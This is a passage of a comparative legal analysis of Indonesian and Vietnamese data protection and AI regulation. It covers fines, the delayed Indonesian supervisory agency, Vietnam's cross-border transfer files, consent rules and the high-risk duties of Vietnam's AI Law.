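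Another constitutional challenge concerned this three-step test. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, the Court upheld the test and ruled that the executive is responsible for judging other countries' data protection. This gives the government considerable freedom, and it has already promised in a trade agreement to recognise the United States' protection as adequate.

The government regulation adds detail on adequacy decisions and binding corporate rules, according to The Star's *New rules likely to unlock cross-border data flows* (2026). But Kurniawan notes that the transfer procedures and the rules on impact assessments still depend partly on the missing agency.

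### Fines, crimes and lawsuits

The agency will be able to issue written warnings, suspend processing, order the deletion of data and impose fines of up to 2% of annual revenue. For a bank with annual revenue of 10 trillion rupiah, the maximum fine would be 200 billion rupiah. A deletion order could be worse than a fine for an AI developer if it covered a dataset that had taken years to build.

The actual fine may be much lower. Under Article 185 of the government regulation, the agency must consider the harm, the length of the breach, the kind of data, the number of people affected, how the breach came to light and how well the company cooperated. It also considers the size of the business and its ability to pay. Untari (2026) notes in *Langgar UU PDP, Perusahaan Bisa Kena Denda hingga 2 Persen Pendapatan* that the agency may set the fine at zero.

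Article 57 lists the breaches that can lead to these sanctions, and Article 10 is not on the list. A bank that ignored every objection to its automated decisions might still be sanctioned under Article 47, which is on the list. That article makes controllers answerable for following the Law's principles, including the principle that processing must guarantee people's rights. The agency could also order the bank to deal with the objections and punish it if it disobeyed. Both routes are plausible, but the bank could reasonably argue that the legislature left Article 10 off the list deliberately.

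The criminal provisions don't depend on the agency. Anyone who intentionally and unlawfully uses another person's data faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to 5 billion rupiah, or both. A court can fine a company up to ten times as much and can also dissolve it. Unlawful use is an offence even without a profit motive or harm. In principle, it could cover a developer that knowingly trained a model on scraped profiles without a lawful basis.

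So far, prosecutors have mostly used the Law against more familiar misconduct. Rajah & Tann Asia counted at least 23 criminal cases, seven civil cases and six Constitutional Court decisions by March 2026. Three convictions from 2025 involved Telegram accounts opened with other people's identities, employee records stolen from government systems and sold on the dark web, and a dormant account that the defendants reactivated with someone else's data. In the last two cases, the courts relied mainly on the older Electronic Information and Transactions Law.

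The Constitutional Court also considered the offence of unlawful disclosure, which carries up to four years in prison. It saw no need for express exemptions for journalism, academic work and art, because other laws and exemptions already protect them. A newspaper that named families wrongly cut off by the cash transfer system could rely on the press law. A programmer who independently tested the system and published sample records as evidence would have weaker protection, and might not learn whether the disclosure was lawful until a prosecution. An express exemption for research into public systems would have helped in such a case.

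People can also sue under Article 12, and the exemptions for the state do not remove that right. In January 2026, three former contract workers sued a company in the West Jakarta District Court, alleging that it had checked their credit histories without their consent or a contractual basis. The court had not decided the case by March. A win would help people challenge the data behind an automated decision, but a household that has just lost its cash transfer probably could not afford a lawsuit.

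### The missing agency

For nearly four years, the Law lacked both detailed rules and a regulator. The government began to fill the first gap on 16 July, when it promulgated Regulation 33 of 2026. Rajah & Tann Asia's *PDP Law Updates* notes that at the start of September practitioners were circulating copies of the regulation, which the State Secretariat had not yet put on its website. Companies lost several weeks of preparation because the six months before the regulation takes effect run from July.

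The second gap remains. Article 58 requires the President to establish the agency, and a draft presidential regulation sets out its structure. The President would appoint its head, who would have three deputies, one each for policy and guidance, dispute resolution, and compliance and enforcement. The agency would report to the President through the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs, but the ministry would not supervise its daily work. The agency would at first borrow staff from the ministry's data protection unit and later absorb them.

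The arrangement would save time because these officials already know the subject. But the agency would depend on a ministry that also promotes the AI industry, and it would have to investigate other parts of the same government. The cash transfer system would be a good test, because an agency that reports through one ministry would need considerable confidence to tell another to stop a programme that the President favours.

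Work on the draft began in late 2022. According to Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026), the President allowed it to proceed in March 2025, a committee of several ministries discussed it until September, and legal review began in October. By March 2026, the draft had reached the State Secretariat and was awaiting the President's approval, according to Rajah & Tann Asia.

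On 21 July, the deputy communications minister, Nezar Patria, expected the government to finish within two months (RRI, *Indonesia Finalizes AI Roadmap and Data Protection Regulation*, 2026), but it did not. On 4 November, Muchtarul Huda, a director at the ministry, told the press that the draft was final and had gone to the President through the State Secretariat, roughly where it had been in March. The ministry had also prepared a task force to handle the transition.

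In the meantime, the ministry handles cases itself. Untari (2026), in *Kasus 5,7 Juta Data Pelanggan Fore Bocor, Komdigi Siapkan Sanksi*, reported in November that the ministry was examining an alleged leak of data from 5.7 million customer accounts at the coffee company Fore, and was preparing sanctions in case it found a breach. But Article 57 gives the agency the power to impose sanctions, so a company that the ministry fined heavily would have an obvious ground for challenging the fine.

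Businesses nevertheless seem to expect enforcement. Wibowo (2026), in *Kadin Luncurkan Asosiasi DPO Indonesia, Perkuat Proteksi Data Pribadi Dunia Usaha*, reports that the national chamber of commerce launched an association of data protection officers in November to prepare for stricter enforcement early in 2027.

### The draft rules on AI

The two draft presidential regulations on AI would add duties that apply whether or not personal data is involved. One sets out a national roadmap for 2026 to 2029 and deals mostly with developing the industry, including its talent and infrastructure. The other, on AI ethics, contains most of the rules for companies.

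According to an article on Mondaq, the ethics draft of 27 January 2026 covers the government, users and five kinds of business actor: sector actors, data providers, developers, system providers and system operators. In a bank's credit scoring, a credit bureau might be the data provider, a software company the developer and the bank the operator. All the business actors would be expected to assess their own systems for bias, privacy, accountability and social risks. Ministries would report regularly on their sectors, receive complaints about ethical violations and forward them to the business concerned.

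The draft has three risk levels. Low-risk systems, such as a chatbot that gives a public office's opening hours, pose little or no threat to rights or public safety. High-risk systems use sensitive data or may significantly affect matters such as employment, health, essential public services and access to finance. The cash transfer system would be high-risk on both grounds.

It might even fall into the third category, unacceptable risk. One of the draft's examples is public social scoring that combines sensitive data to decide who can use certain services. The drafters presumably meant governments that punish people for their opinions or behaviour, but any means test that uses AI also combines financial data to decide who gets help. The final text should distinguish means testing from social scoring, because otherwise the regulation would classify one of the government's own plans as unacceptable.

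Real-time face recognition that monitors people in public without a legal basis is another example of unacceptable risk. Article 17 of the data protection law already forbids using cameras in public places to identify people, except for crime prevention and law enforcement, but it is also not on the list of breaches that lead to administrative sanctions. The ethics draft would not fill this gap because it has no sanctions of its own.

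Human oversight is not a firm requirement either. Mondaq lists it, along with bias tests and audit trails, among the measures that high-risk systems may need. It also advises companies to make sure that low-risk systems do not mislead users, which a company could do by labelling a chatbot as AI. However, its account of the draft does not mention a specific duty to label AI-generated content.

Ministries and sector actors would have two years to prepare. The monitoring rules would not apply to national defence or to non-commercial research and testing.

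### Two years of nearly finished drafts

Officials worked on both drafts in 2025. Noer and Putra attribute the delay to long consultations and to coordination between ministries, some of which found that the drafts overlapped with areas they already regulated. In June 2026, when the drafts were with the State Secretariat, Juwita reported that large American technology companies were putting pressure on the government. The timing suggests that the companies hoped to influence the final text, but it does not show that they caused the delay. The delay had begun long before, and the disagreements between ministries are enough to explain it.

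In July, Nezar reassured the industry at a US-ASEAN Business Council dinner, promising that the roadmap would support innovation rather than restrict it. He also described three risk classes, low, moderate and high, according to Antara News' *Indonesia to set up independent personal data protection agency* (2026). The January draft, by contrast, has no moderate class but does have an unacceptable one. Nezar may only have been simplifying, but if the government has dropped the unacceptable class, it has removed the draft's clearest limit.

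In July, Noer and Putra still thought both regulations could come into force by the end of the year. On 30 October, the ministry said it was still formulating them. Nezar first wanted to map developments in AI comprehensively, so that the rules would not become "overly burdensome".

### Regulation by decree or by statute

The Jakarta Post has criticised the whole approach in its editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026), calling executive orders and decrees "fundamentally insufficient for a technology this consequential". This view has good legal grounds. A presidential regulation ranks below a statute, so it cannot create crimes or remove the exemptions in Article 15. A later president could also replace it without asking parliament.

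The opposing argument is that Indonesia could not enforce detailed rules even if it had them. Noer and Putra point out that regulators are still learning to oversee AI and that companies depend heavily on foreign models and cloud services, over which Indonesian authorities have limited power. Small local firms might be the only ones to comply. Noer and Putra would prefer lighter rules with a compulsory review every two or three years, and more use of regulatory sandboxes, which Indonesia already has for finance and health.

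This is a good argument against detailed technical requirements for companies, and the four years without a data protection agency support it. It applies much less to the government's own systems. The President can instruct ministries directly, and could use the ethics regulation to require that an official with access to the facts review each household's case before its payments stop. Such a rule would not burden start-ups or need a new agency. Leaving this to self-assessment would be a serious omission in the regulation.

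Binding duties with penalties for private companies will probably need a statute. On 17 November 2026, the parliamentary commission responsible for communications proposed adding an AI bill to the 2027 legislative programme. *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (Putra, 2026) reports that the commission's deputy chair, Dave Laksono, argued that Indonesia was falling behind neighbours such as Malaysia and Singapore. Neither country has a general AI statute, so Vietnam, which has one, would have been a better example.

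The commission did not press hard for the AI bill. It is still working on cybersecurity and broadcasting bills, and it let the legislation committee decide how urgent the AI bill was. The committee's chair, Bob Hasan, was willing to put it on the short-term list if an academic draft, the background study that accompanies an Indonesian bill, was available. Otherwise it would go on the medium-term list, and the government could be using AI to decide on cash transfers well before parliament debates the bill.

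## Vietnam's Personal Data Protection Law: transfer files and AI processing

Unlike Indonesia, Vietnam has a working data protection regulator, the Ministry of Public Security, which also runs the police. A company that sends personal data out of Vietnam must file a written assessment of the transfer with the ministry, which can stop the transfer if it sees a threat to national security. In the other four countries, the company mostly assesses the transfer itself and keeps the assessment in its own records.

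These duties come from the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Personal Data Protection* (Law 91/2025/QH15, 2025) and the Government of Vietnam's *Decree Elaborating on Certain Articles and Implementation Measures* (Decree 356/2025, 2025). Both took effect on 1 January 2026, the day after the government issued the decree. Some English summaries still describe earlier drafts, which can differ greatly from the final text. The bill went from 68 articles to 39 before it passed, according to VietNamNet's *New data law allows penalties up to 10x profit from violations*.

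### What counts as a transfer

Article 20 of the Law lists three kinds of transfer. A furniture retailer in Da Nang makes one by copying its customer database to a server in Singapore, sending a customer's address to a supplier in Thailand, or using a platform outside Vietnam to process data collected in Vietnam. The third kind covers most work with foreign AI models, including pasting one customer's message into a prompt. The rule also applies to organisations based abroad, so it covers a foreign app that collects data from people in Vietnam even if the app has no office there.

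The decree goes slightly further on storage. It also covers moving data to the "cloud computing services of foreign service providers", without specifying where the servers are. Under a literal reading, the retailer would make a transfer by using an American company's data centre in Hanoi. The retailer could dispute this reading, because the Law refers only to storage outside Vietnam and a decree ranks below a law, but most companies would probably find it cheaper to file than to dispute it.

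### The transfer file

The retailer does not need permission before it starts using an American model for customer service. It must prepare a transfer impact assessment and submit it to the ministry within 60 days of starting, so by 30 April if it starts on 1 March. The assessment file contains a report on an official form, a copy of the contract with the recipient and the retailer's data protection policies. ASEAN's model clauses could serve as the contract, but the retailer would still have to submit the file.

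The report is the difficult part. The retailer must explain why it sends the data and how it obtained consent, draw a diagram of the data flows, and assess how well the recipient protects the data. It must also supply diagrams of the recipient's systems that hold the data and describe how the recipient passes the data on to others. A large AI company is unlikely to draw such diagrams for a furniture retailer, which would have to rely on published documentation.

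The ministry has 15 days to decide whether the file meets the requirements. If it does not, the retailer has 30 days to complete it and may be fined if it fails to do so. By then it could be mid-June, three and a half months after customers' messages began leaving the country.

Most companies seem to fail this review. Index.vn's *Less than 20 percent of cross-border personal data impact assessments meet standards* (2026) reports that regulators consider the share of satisfactory files low. Some companies are no doubt careless, but a pass rate under 20% also suggests that the form requires information many of them cannot obtain.

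A company files once for its whole period of operation rather than for each transfer. It must update the file every six months if it has new purposes or has changed the parties involved, for instance by switching to another model provider. But it must report a reorganisation, a new line of business related to the data, or a change in the details of its outside data protection adviser within ten days.

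The ministry's power to stop a transfer is narrower than its power to review the file. Under Article 20, the ministry can stop a transfer when it discovers that someone is using the data for activities that may harm national defence or national security. The decree also allows this for breaches of data protection rules that may cause such harm. An incomplete file is not enough by itself. If the American company trained its model on customer complaints about sofas without disclosing it, the ministry would have trouble justifying a stop order unless it interpreted national security very broadly. Neither the law nor the decree defines the harm, and the ministry makes the decision itself.

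The ministry can also inspect a company's transfers once a year, and at other times after a leak or a suspected breach.

### Exemptions, and two tests

| Exempt from the transfer file | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers by competent state agencies | Law | A tax office sends records to a foreign tax office |
| Storing employees' data in a cloud service | Law | A factory keeps its payroll on a foreign server |
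| People transferring their own data | Law | A student emails her CV to a university abroad |
| Lawful journalism and media work | Decree | A newspaper sends an interview to a foreign partner |
| Data already lawfully made public | Decree | A company copies a published list of directors |
| Emergencies affecting life, health or property, and certain legal duties | Decree | A hospital sends a patient's records to doctors abroad |
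| Managing staff across borders under labour rules and collective agreements | Decree | A subsidiary reports promotions to its parent company |
| Contracts and procedures for cross-border transport, logistics, remittances, payments, accommodation, visas and scholarships | Decree | A travel agent books a hotel in Bangkok |

The last exemption could be much wider than it appears in the table, because the English text does not make clear whether "contract conclusion" covers any contract or only contracts for the listed services. If it covers any contract, much of online commerce would need no file for the data used to sign up customers.

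The exemption for employees' data clearly covers a garment factory that stores 900 workers' payroll records in a foreign cloud service. It is unclear whether it still applies if the factory uses an AI tool in the same cloud to predict which workers will resign, because the Law exempts storing the data and the factory would also be analysing them on a foreign platform. The exemption for managing staff might cover a multinational whose labour rules provide for such transfers, but it would not obviously cover a factory with no operations abroad. Neither exemption covers job applicants' CVs, because applicants are not employees.

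Even when a factory needs no transfer file, the decree requires its cloud contract to specify compliance with Vietnamese data protection law. The data must also be encrypted in storage and in transit, which still allows a hosted model to decrypt and read them.

A student in Hue who types her own exam results into a foreign chatbot is transferring her own data, so she does not have to file anything. The chatbot's operator probably does, because Article 20 separately lists overseas organisations that use a foreign platform to process data collected in Vietnam, and the operator does that when it stores her conversation or trains on it. The operator could argue that it is also exempt because the student made the transfer, but on that reading almost any foreign app could avoid the duty by having its users enter the data themselves.

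The student's exemption does not cover other people's data, such as her mother's asthma, because her mother is not the one making the transfer. The Law applies to individuals and, unlike Thailand's, has no general exemption for household use, so on a literal reading the student would have to file an assessment. The decree provides a form for individuals. The ministry is unlikely to expect an assessment from her, but if she works at a bank and pastes in a customer's complaint, the bank will need a file.

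Start-ups and small enterprises must also file their transfers. Article 38 lets them skip the general impact assessment of their processing, the updating of files and the appointment of data protection staff, but it does not mention Article 20, which requires the transfer file. *Making Sense of Vietnam's Latest Data Protection and Governance Regime* (Shivhare, Lee and Paulger, 2025), an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes a five-year exemption from the transfer file for these firms, but Article 38 does not support this. They apparently need not update the file, but they lose this relief if they process sensitive data directly, provide processing services or process the data of at least 100,000 people.

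### Consent and training data

Companies generally need consent to process personal data. Consent must be voluntary and informed, and a company must obtain it separately for each purpose. Silence does not count as consent, and the decree forbids consent by default. The opt-outs that Singapore's regulator seems to tolerate for AI training would therefore not count as consent in Vietnam. The company must keep a record of each consent because it has the burden of proof in a dispute.

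Article 19 lists the other lawful bases: emergencies, responses to acts that infringe someone's legitimate interests, threats to security, the work of state agencies, performing an agreement with the person, and other cases that a law provides for. Shivhare and colleagues point out that there is no general legitimate-interests basis.

A bank in Thailand or Indonesia could train a fraud detector under legitimate interests, but a Vietnamese bank would have to prove that the training was a necessary response to acts infringing its own or its customers' interests. That argument works well for blocking a stolen card, but less well for training a model on the payments of millions of honest customers, most of whom fraudsters have never targeted.

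Article 10 of the decree permits organisations to use personal data to research and develop AI systems, but only if they comply with data protection rules, including the rule on consent. It therefore allows very little that those rules do not already allow.

The recruiter would find it particularly hard to train a model on its old CVs. Article 25 requires employers to delete unsuccessful applicants' data unless the applicants have agreed otherwise, so the company should have deleted most of the CVs before it thought of training a model to rank candidates.

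Scraping the web is also difficult to justify. Lawfully published data need no transfer file, but publication is not one of the lawful bases in Article 19. A developer could cite Article 16, under which published data should be easy to access and use. That provision gives some support for scraping but does not clearly permit training on whatever people have posted.

When someone withdraws consent, the company must reply within two working days and stop processing within 15 days, or 20 if a processor or third party must also stop. It may extend the time once. These periods are more realistic than Indonesia's 72 hours. Withdrawal does not affect earlier processing, so a developer can argue that it may keep a model it has already trained. This argument is weaker if the model can still reproduce the person's data. A company that cannot delete data for a justifiable reason must tell the person.

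Vietnam's unusually long list of sensitive data includes location, bank transactions, credit information and data from tracking people's behaviour on online services. A log of someone's conversations with a chatbot may well belong in the last group. If so, the chatbot's operator would have to restrict access to the log and tell users that the data are sensitive when asking for consent.

### Article 30 and the right not to take part

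Article 30 of the Law covers AI, big data, cloud computing, blockchain and virtual worlds. Developers must use personal data for the correct purpose and only within the necessary scope. They must build in data protection, control access, and classify AI processing by risk so that the protection matches the level of risk. The Law does not define the risk levels, though the separate AI Law imposes its own duties for high-risk systems. Processing must also be consistent with "Vietnamese ethical standards and cultural traditions", which a developer would find hard to test for.

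Article 30 gives people no right against an automated decision, but Article 10 of the decree comes much closer. A controller must notify people of automated processing, explain how the algorithm works and how it affects their rights and interests, and give them options for exercising a right to opt out. The official Vietnamese text, the Government of Vietnam's *Nghị định quy định chi tiết một số điều* (2025), calls this "quyền không tham gia", the right not to take part.

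The right is broader than Indonesia's right to object because it does not require the decision to be solely automated or to have a significant effect. Taken literally, it would let people opt out of a film app's recommendations as well as a bank's credit model.

But the decree does not specify what happens after someone opts out. As can happen when someone withdraws consent in Malaysia, a loan applicant who opts out before the decision may be refused the loan, and opting out afterwards would not entitle her to a new decision. The bank has no duty to have a person assess her instead, and it has to explain only the algorithm's general principles.

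The right is binding, unlike the advice on human review in Malaysia's guideline. A bank would probably fail if it argued that the government had created a right the Law does not contain, because Article 30 requires the government to supply the details and Article 4 already lets people object to processing.

Article 27 also bars lenders from using people's credit information to score them without their consent. The decree requires financial companies to log all their processing of personal data and review their compliance every year. These logs could show which of a borrower's data a scoring model had used, which would help her prove an error.

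The decree also protects information that AI infers about people. If a shop uses a model to infer from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, and the inference can help identify her, the shop must protect it as personal data. People can also have profiles of themselves corrected, anonymised or deleted. The decree requires multi-factor authentication for big data systems and continuous monitoring of who accesses the data.

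A company that processes data for others may need a certificate from the ministry. The services on the decree's list include credit scoring, collecting data from websites and automated processing with AI. An applicant must be established under Vietnamese law, have a Vietnamese citizen living in Vietnam in charge of the processing, and have impact assessment files that have passed the ministry's review. The last requirement could be a serious obstacle if so few transfer files pass.

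A foreign AI company that runs a model for Vietnamese banks seems to offer a listed service, but it cannot obtain a certificate without a Vietnamese entity. The decree does not explain whether the company must create such an entity or can operate without a certificate.

### Fines

Article 8 sets the maximum fine for an unlawful transfer at 5% of the organisation's revenue in the previous year. For a company with revenue of $200 million, the maximum is $10 million. Under Indonesia's 2% limit, the same company would face at most $4 million. The Vietnamese Law does not specify whether revenue earned in other countries counts.

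Most other breaches carry a maximum fine of 3 billion dong, which Shivhare and colleagues convert to about $115,000. The company would risk that amount if it trained a model on its customers' data without their consent, and about 87 times as much if it unlawfully sent the same data abroad. A large company therefore has far more reason to get its transfer file right than to ask its customers for consent.

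The maximum fine for a faulty transfer is 5% of revenue or 3 billion dong, whichever is higher. The 3 billion dong limit therefore applies to companies with revenue below 60 billion dong. A start-up with revenue of 10 billion dong could be fined up to 30% of its revenue.

The fine for selling personal data can reach ten times the illegal gain. The maximum fine for an individual is half that for an organisation. People can also sue for compensation.

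### Important data and local storage

Two other laws affect where a company may keep its data. The Law on Data (Law 60/2024/QH15), in force since July 2025, covers all digital data. It has special rules for important data and core data. Important data can affect matters such as national security, the economy or public health, while core data directly affect them. According to Shivhare and colleagues, transfers of either must protect national defence, security and the public interest.

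Vietnam's cybersecurity law covers local data storage. Rahmat Lim's *Vietnam’s new Cybersecurity Law to come into effect 1 July 2026* (2026) explains that Law 116/2025/QH15 replaces the 2018 version. The new law keeps the local storage rules for foreign service providers and the requirement that they open representative offices, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes revised cybersecurity law, retains data localization rules* (2025).

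A 2022 decree lists the data that must stay in Vietnam, including users' personal information, account names, IP addresses and connections with friends and groups. The government issued the decree under the 2018 law, so companies should check whether newer rules have replaced it.

A ride-hailing company with five million passengers could fall under all three laws. Its records of names, phone numbers and journeys are personal data, and the locations are sensitive personal data. The cybersecurity law may require the company to store these records in Vietnam. If the records reveal traffic around military bases, the authorities might also treat them as important data.

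If the company wants a foreign model to analyse the journeys, it needs a transfer file but not a second assessment under the Law on Data. Article 42 of Decree 356 settles this point, which Shivhare and colleagues describe as uncertain, by making the personal data file sufficient for important or core data that are also personal. Any of the company's road maps and sensor readings that contain no personal data stay under the Law on Data alone. The company must still store data locally, but this duty does not by itself forbid sending a copy abroad. It could keep the full database in Vietnam and send the foreign model only the data needed for the analysis.

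A fourth law, the Law on Data Security, will complicate this further. The National Assembly passed it in November 2026 with 468 of 474 votes, according to Nam Anh's *Luật An ninh dữ liệu thiết lập cơ chế bảo vệ* (2026). VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026) reports that the law sorts data into five levels by the harm an incident could cause. Level 5 data may not leave Vietnam unless the prime minister or another law allows it.

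The law will also require AI developers that process data at level 3 or above to use training data from lawful sources and to guard against data poisoning, which means corrupting that data to change how a model behaves. AI systems that plan and decide autonomously will need security logs and people who can suspend the systems.

| Law | Data covered | Rule on transfer or storage | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
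| Personal Data Protection Law | Personal data | File with the ministry within 60 days | 1 January 2026 |
| Law on Data | All digital data, with special rules for important and core data | Transfers must protect security and the public interest | 1 July 2025 |
| Cybersecurity Law | Data about users of online services | Local storage for certain services | 1 July 2026 |
| Law on Data Security | Data at five risk levels | Security assessment at levels 4 and 5; level 5 generally stays in Vietnam | 1 July 2027 |

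### Security, business and the police

The government justifies these controls partly as a response to crime. Đại Đoàn Kết's *Luật An ninh dữ liệu* (2026) reports the government's figures for 2025, which include about 552,000 cyberattacks, 5,230 organisations harmed and some 300 cases of personal data illegally offered for sale. Data theft is plainly a large problem, but not all the figures are reliable. The 300 cases supposedly involved just over 1.7 million records in total, yet one of them alone involved more than 160 million, taken from a credit institution.

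Sovereignty is the other argument for controlling transfers, and the better one. Báo Chính phủ's *Chủ động bảo vệ tài nguyên dữ liệu quốc gia* (2026) says the data security law is meant to manage and protect data under Vietnam's jurisdiction, protect people's lawful interests and develop the data economy. Vietnamese officials cannot easily inspect a server in another country, and a foreign court might order its owner to hand over the data. With a transfer file, the ministry at least knows who holds the data. The crime figures are weaker support, because neither a transfer file nor local storage stops a thief from breaking into a badly secured server in Vietnam.

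Businesses object mainly to the burden of the transfer requirements, which Andersen in Vietnam (2026), a business adviser, calls significant for multinationals and for companies that use cloud services with foreign servers. The furniture retailer has to file much as a hospital that exports genetic data does, although a leak of customer complaints about sofas would do far less harm.

During the debate on the data security law, a deputy proposed that companies assess low-risk transfers themselves, notify the authorities of medium-risk ones and seek prior approval only for high-risk ones, according to Đại Đoàn Kết's *Đề nghị xác định ba cơ chế trong chuyển và xử lý* (2026). This would be more sensible than the present rules. It would also be better for security, because the hospital can currently send its genetic data abroad two months before the ministry sees the file. The new law moves in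 this direction by concentrating its security assessments on levels 4 and 5, but the retailer would apparently still have to file.

The objection to the Ministry of Public Security's role is harder to answer, because the ministry enforces the data protection law and can also demand information about users from the companies it regulates. It drafted the cybersecurity law, according to its own *National Assembly passes Law on Cybersecurity* (2025), and the new data law, according to Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam to strengthen data governance for development and competitiveness* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity Law, including government access to data provisions* describes a duty on domestic and foreign companies to supply user information for investigations after a verified request. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch opposed the 2018 cybersecurity law partly because it made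 companies hand over users' data.

Shivhare and colleagues observe that Vietnam's enforcement arrangement ties data protection closely to national security and public order. In the EU, by contrast, independent authorities enforce the GDPR.

A woman who learned that the police had obtained her conversations with a chatbot, and thought they had no good reason, would have to complain to an agency within the same ministry as the police. State agencies can process data for their work without consent, and they need neither an impact assessment nor a transfer file. Article 4 also requires people to exercise their rights without infringing the interests of the State. She could sue, but she would first have to find out what the police had done.

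Article 7 prohibits processing personal data to oppose the State, which could threaten a group that keeps a list of imprisoned activists.

The ministry has investigators, technical staff and a short deadline for reviewing each file. These help when a person complains about a company, but they do not make the ministry a fair judge of complaints about the police. An independent office could handle complaints about state bodies, and the ministry could keep its power to stop dangerous transfers.

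## Vietnam's AI Law: binding duties on logs and human control

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence (Law 134/2025/QH15), in force since 1 March 2026, requires a company with a high-risk system to have someone who can step in when the system goes wrong. The country's data protection rules let people opt out of automated processing but do not include this requirement. The Ministry of Science and Technology administers the AI law, so a company may have to deal with that ministry about its model and with the Ministry of Public Security about the personal data the model uses.

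### Providers, deployers and the people affected

Suppose a private university in Hanoi buys software from a company in Singapore to mark its final exam essays. Under the definitions in LuatVietnam's English text of the law, *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), the company is a developer because it built the system and controls its training data. It is also the provider because it puts the system on the market under its own name. The university is the deployer because it uses the system in its professional work, and a lecturer who works with the marks is a user. The students are "affected persons". If the university sold the software to other colleges under its own brand, it would also become a provider, even though someone else wrote the code.

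The university is the controller of its students' essays and the company is at most a processor, but the company has more duties under the AI Law. The company must design the software so that people can intervene, even if it runs on the university's computers and the company never sees an essay.

Someone who uses AI only for private purposes is not a deployer. The law also exempts AI used exclusively for national defence, security or cryptography, so the police could probably run a surveillance system for security work without meeting any of the law's requirements.

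### Three tiers and a list of 46 systems

A high-risk system is one that could significantly damage life, health, people's rights or the national interest. A medium-risk system could confuse or manipulate people because they do not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. All other systems are low-risk.

The provider classifies its own system before putting it into service. It is legally responsible for the accuracy of the classification, as Dương explains in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* For a medium-risk or high-risk system, the provider must also prepare a dossier and notify the ministry through an online portal. The portal issues an identification code automatically, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), so the ministry does not examine the classification first. The university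 can rely on the company's classification unless its own changes to the system raise the risk.

The guiding decree, Decree 142, took effect on 1 May 2026. It excludes certain internal systems, office tools and back-end processing from the upper risk tiers. Classification applies only to AI systems, not to standalone models, according to index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low*. A laboratory that releases only a model therefore has nothing to classify, while a company that builds a chatbot on that model has a system to classify.

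The heavier duties apply only to systems on an official list (Tilleke & Gibbins, *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026), although the definition of high risk could cover many systems. LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the list, which the prime minister's office issued on 30 June and which took effect on 15 August.

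| Sector | Listed systems | Example | Systems needing outside certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 3 | Automated marking that counts towards official results | 0 |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | Stopping benefits automatically on suspicion of fraud | 4 |
| Healthcare | 2 | Surgical robots | 1 |
| Banking | 2 | Loan decisions without a credit officer's approval | 0 |
| Judicial proceedings | 1 | Large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases | 1 |
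| Transport | 31 | Automatic take-off and landing clearance | 0 |

Two-thirds of the high-risk list concerns transport, mostly aviation. The list omits hiring, medical diagnosis and most social assistance. A recruiter's CV-ranking system is therefore not high-risk in Vietnam, although it can keep people out of work. A system that assigns aircraft to boarding gates is high-risk if no airport employee approves its choices.

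Many entries apply only when no human approves the decision. Automated lending counts only if the system makes the final decision, the loan reaches a threshold set by the State Bank, and there is no "independent approval by a credit officer". A bank can therefore avoid the heavier duties by having an officer approve each loan. The ministry could use the word "independent" to challenge a bank whose officer approved loans without reading the applications. But it inspects low-risk systems only after an incident or a complaint, or when it sees a need to check their safety.

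The rule is also awkward for the software's provider, which has to classify the system even though the bank decides whether an officer looks at the result. If the bank later drops the officer's check, the system's risk rises, and the provider and the bank must classify it again.

Human approval does not exempt the essay-marking software, because its entry has no such condition. Another education entry covers large-scale AI that uses uncontrolled data to supply self-study content for the curriculum. A popular chatbot trained on the open web could fall under this entry if it offered lessons for Vietnamese schools.

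### What the university and its supplier must do

The company must complete a conformity assessment, which confirms that the software meets the law's requirements, before the university uses it and again after any significant change. It may do this itself or hire a registered assessor, but six of the 46 systems need certification from a registered assessor. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's new AI Decree 142* noted in May that it was unclear which organisations were licensed to do this work. It also says that providers must publish the results on the portal.

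The company also needs a risk management system. Dương writes in *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?* that this system must cover risks to human rights and safety that arise while the company designs and supplies the software. The law also requires the company to manage its training, testing and validation data so that they suit the system's purpose, as far as is technically possible. If the company trained the software only on essays from Hanoi and the software marked down southern vocabulary, the company would have trouble showing that it had met this duty. But the law sets no maximum error rate for putting the software on the market.

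Article 14 requires the company to keep technical documents and operating logs "at a level necessary for conformity assessment and post-deployment inspection". It does not specify what a log should record or how long the company should keep it. Thailand's draft AI act would set a minimum of six months. Under Article 28, the parties must hand over logs and training data during an inspection if these help to identify the cause of an incident or who was responsible for it.

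The company and the university share the duty of human control. The company must design the software so that people can supervise it and intervene, and the university must preserve their ability to do so while the software is running. Article 7 prohibits anyone from disabling or falsifying these controls. In practice, the university needs someone who understands the software well enough to notice strange marks and has the authority to stop the marking. The duty does not require anyone to read every essay, or give a student who disputes her mark the right to have a lecturer re-mark her essay.

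Article 4 goes further in principle, calling for human control over "all decisions and behaviors of AI systems". The ministry could cite it against a recruiter whose software rejects applicants without human supervision, but the detailed duties that would put the principle into practice apply only to the listed systems.

The rules on serious incidents apply to every tier. A serious incident is one that causes or is likely to cause significant damage, for instance to health, rights, property or public order. If an update made the software fail every essay over a thousand words and students lost their scholarships, the university and the company would probably have to report it. Tilleke & Gibbins give the deadlines as 72 hours for an urgent incident and five working days for other serious ones, with a follow-up report within 15 days. The university and the company must both preserve the relevant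 logs, and the company must fix, suspend or recall the software. If personal data also leaked, data protection reporting rules would apply as well.

Malaysia's planned bill would introduce this kind of incident reporting, which is already law in Vietnam. Vietnamese authorities can also order a provider to suspend or recall a system.

The duty to explain is weaker. Inspectors can ask about the software's purpose, its main types of input, how it works in functional terms and how the company controls its risks. Students and lecturers are entitled to public information about how it works and to warnings about its risks. Neither the company nor the university has to disclose source code, detailed algorithms or trade secrets. A student could learn that the software assesses argument and grammar without learning why it gave her five out of ten.

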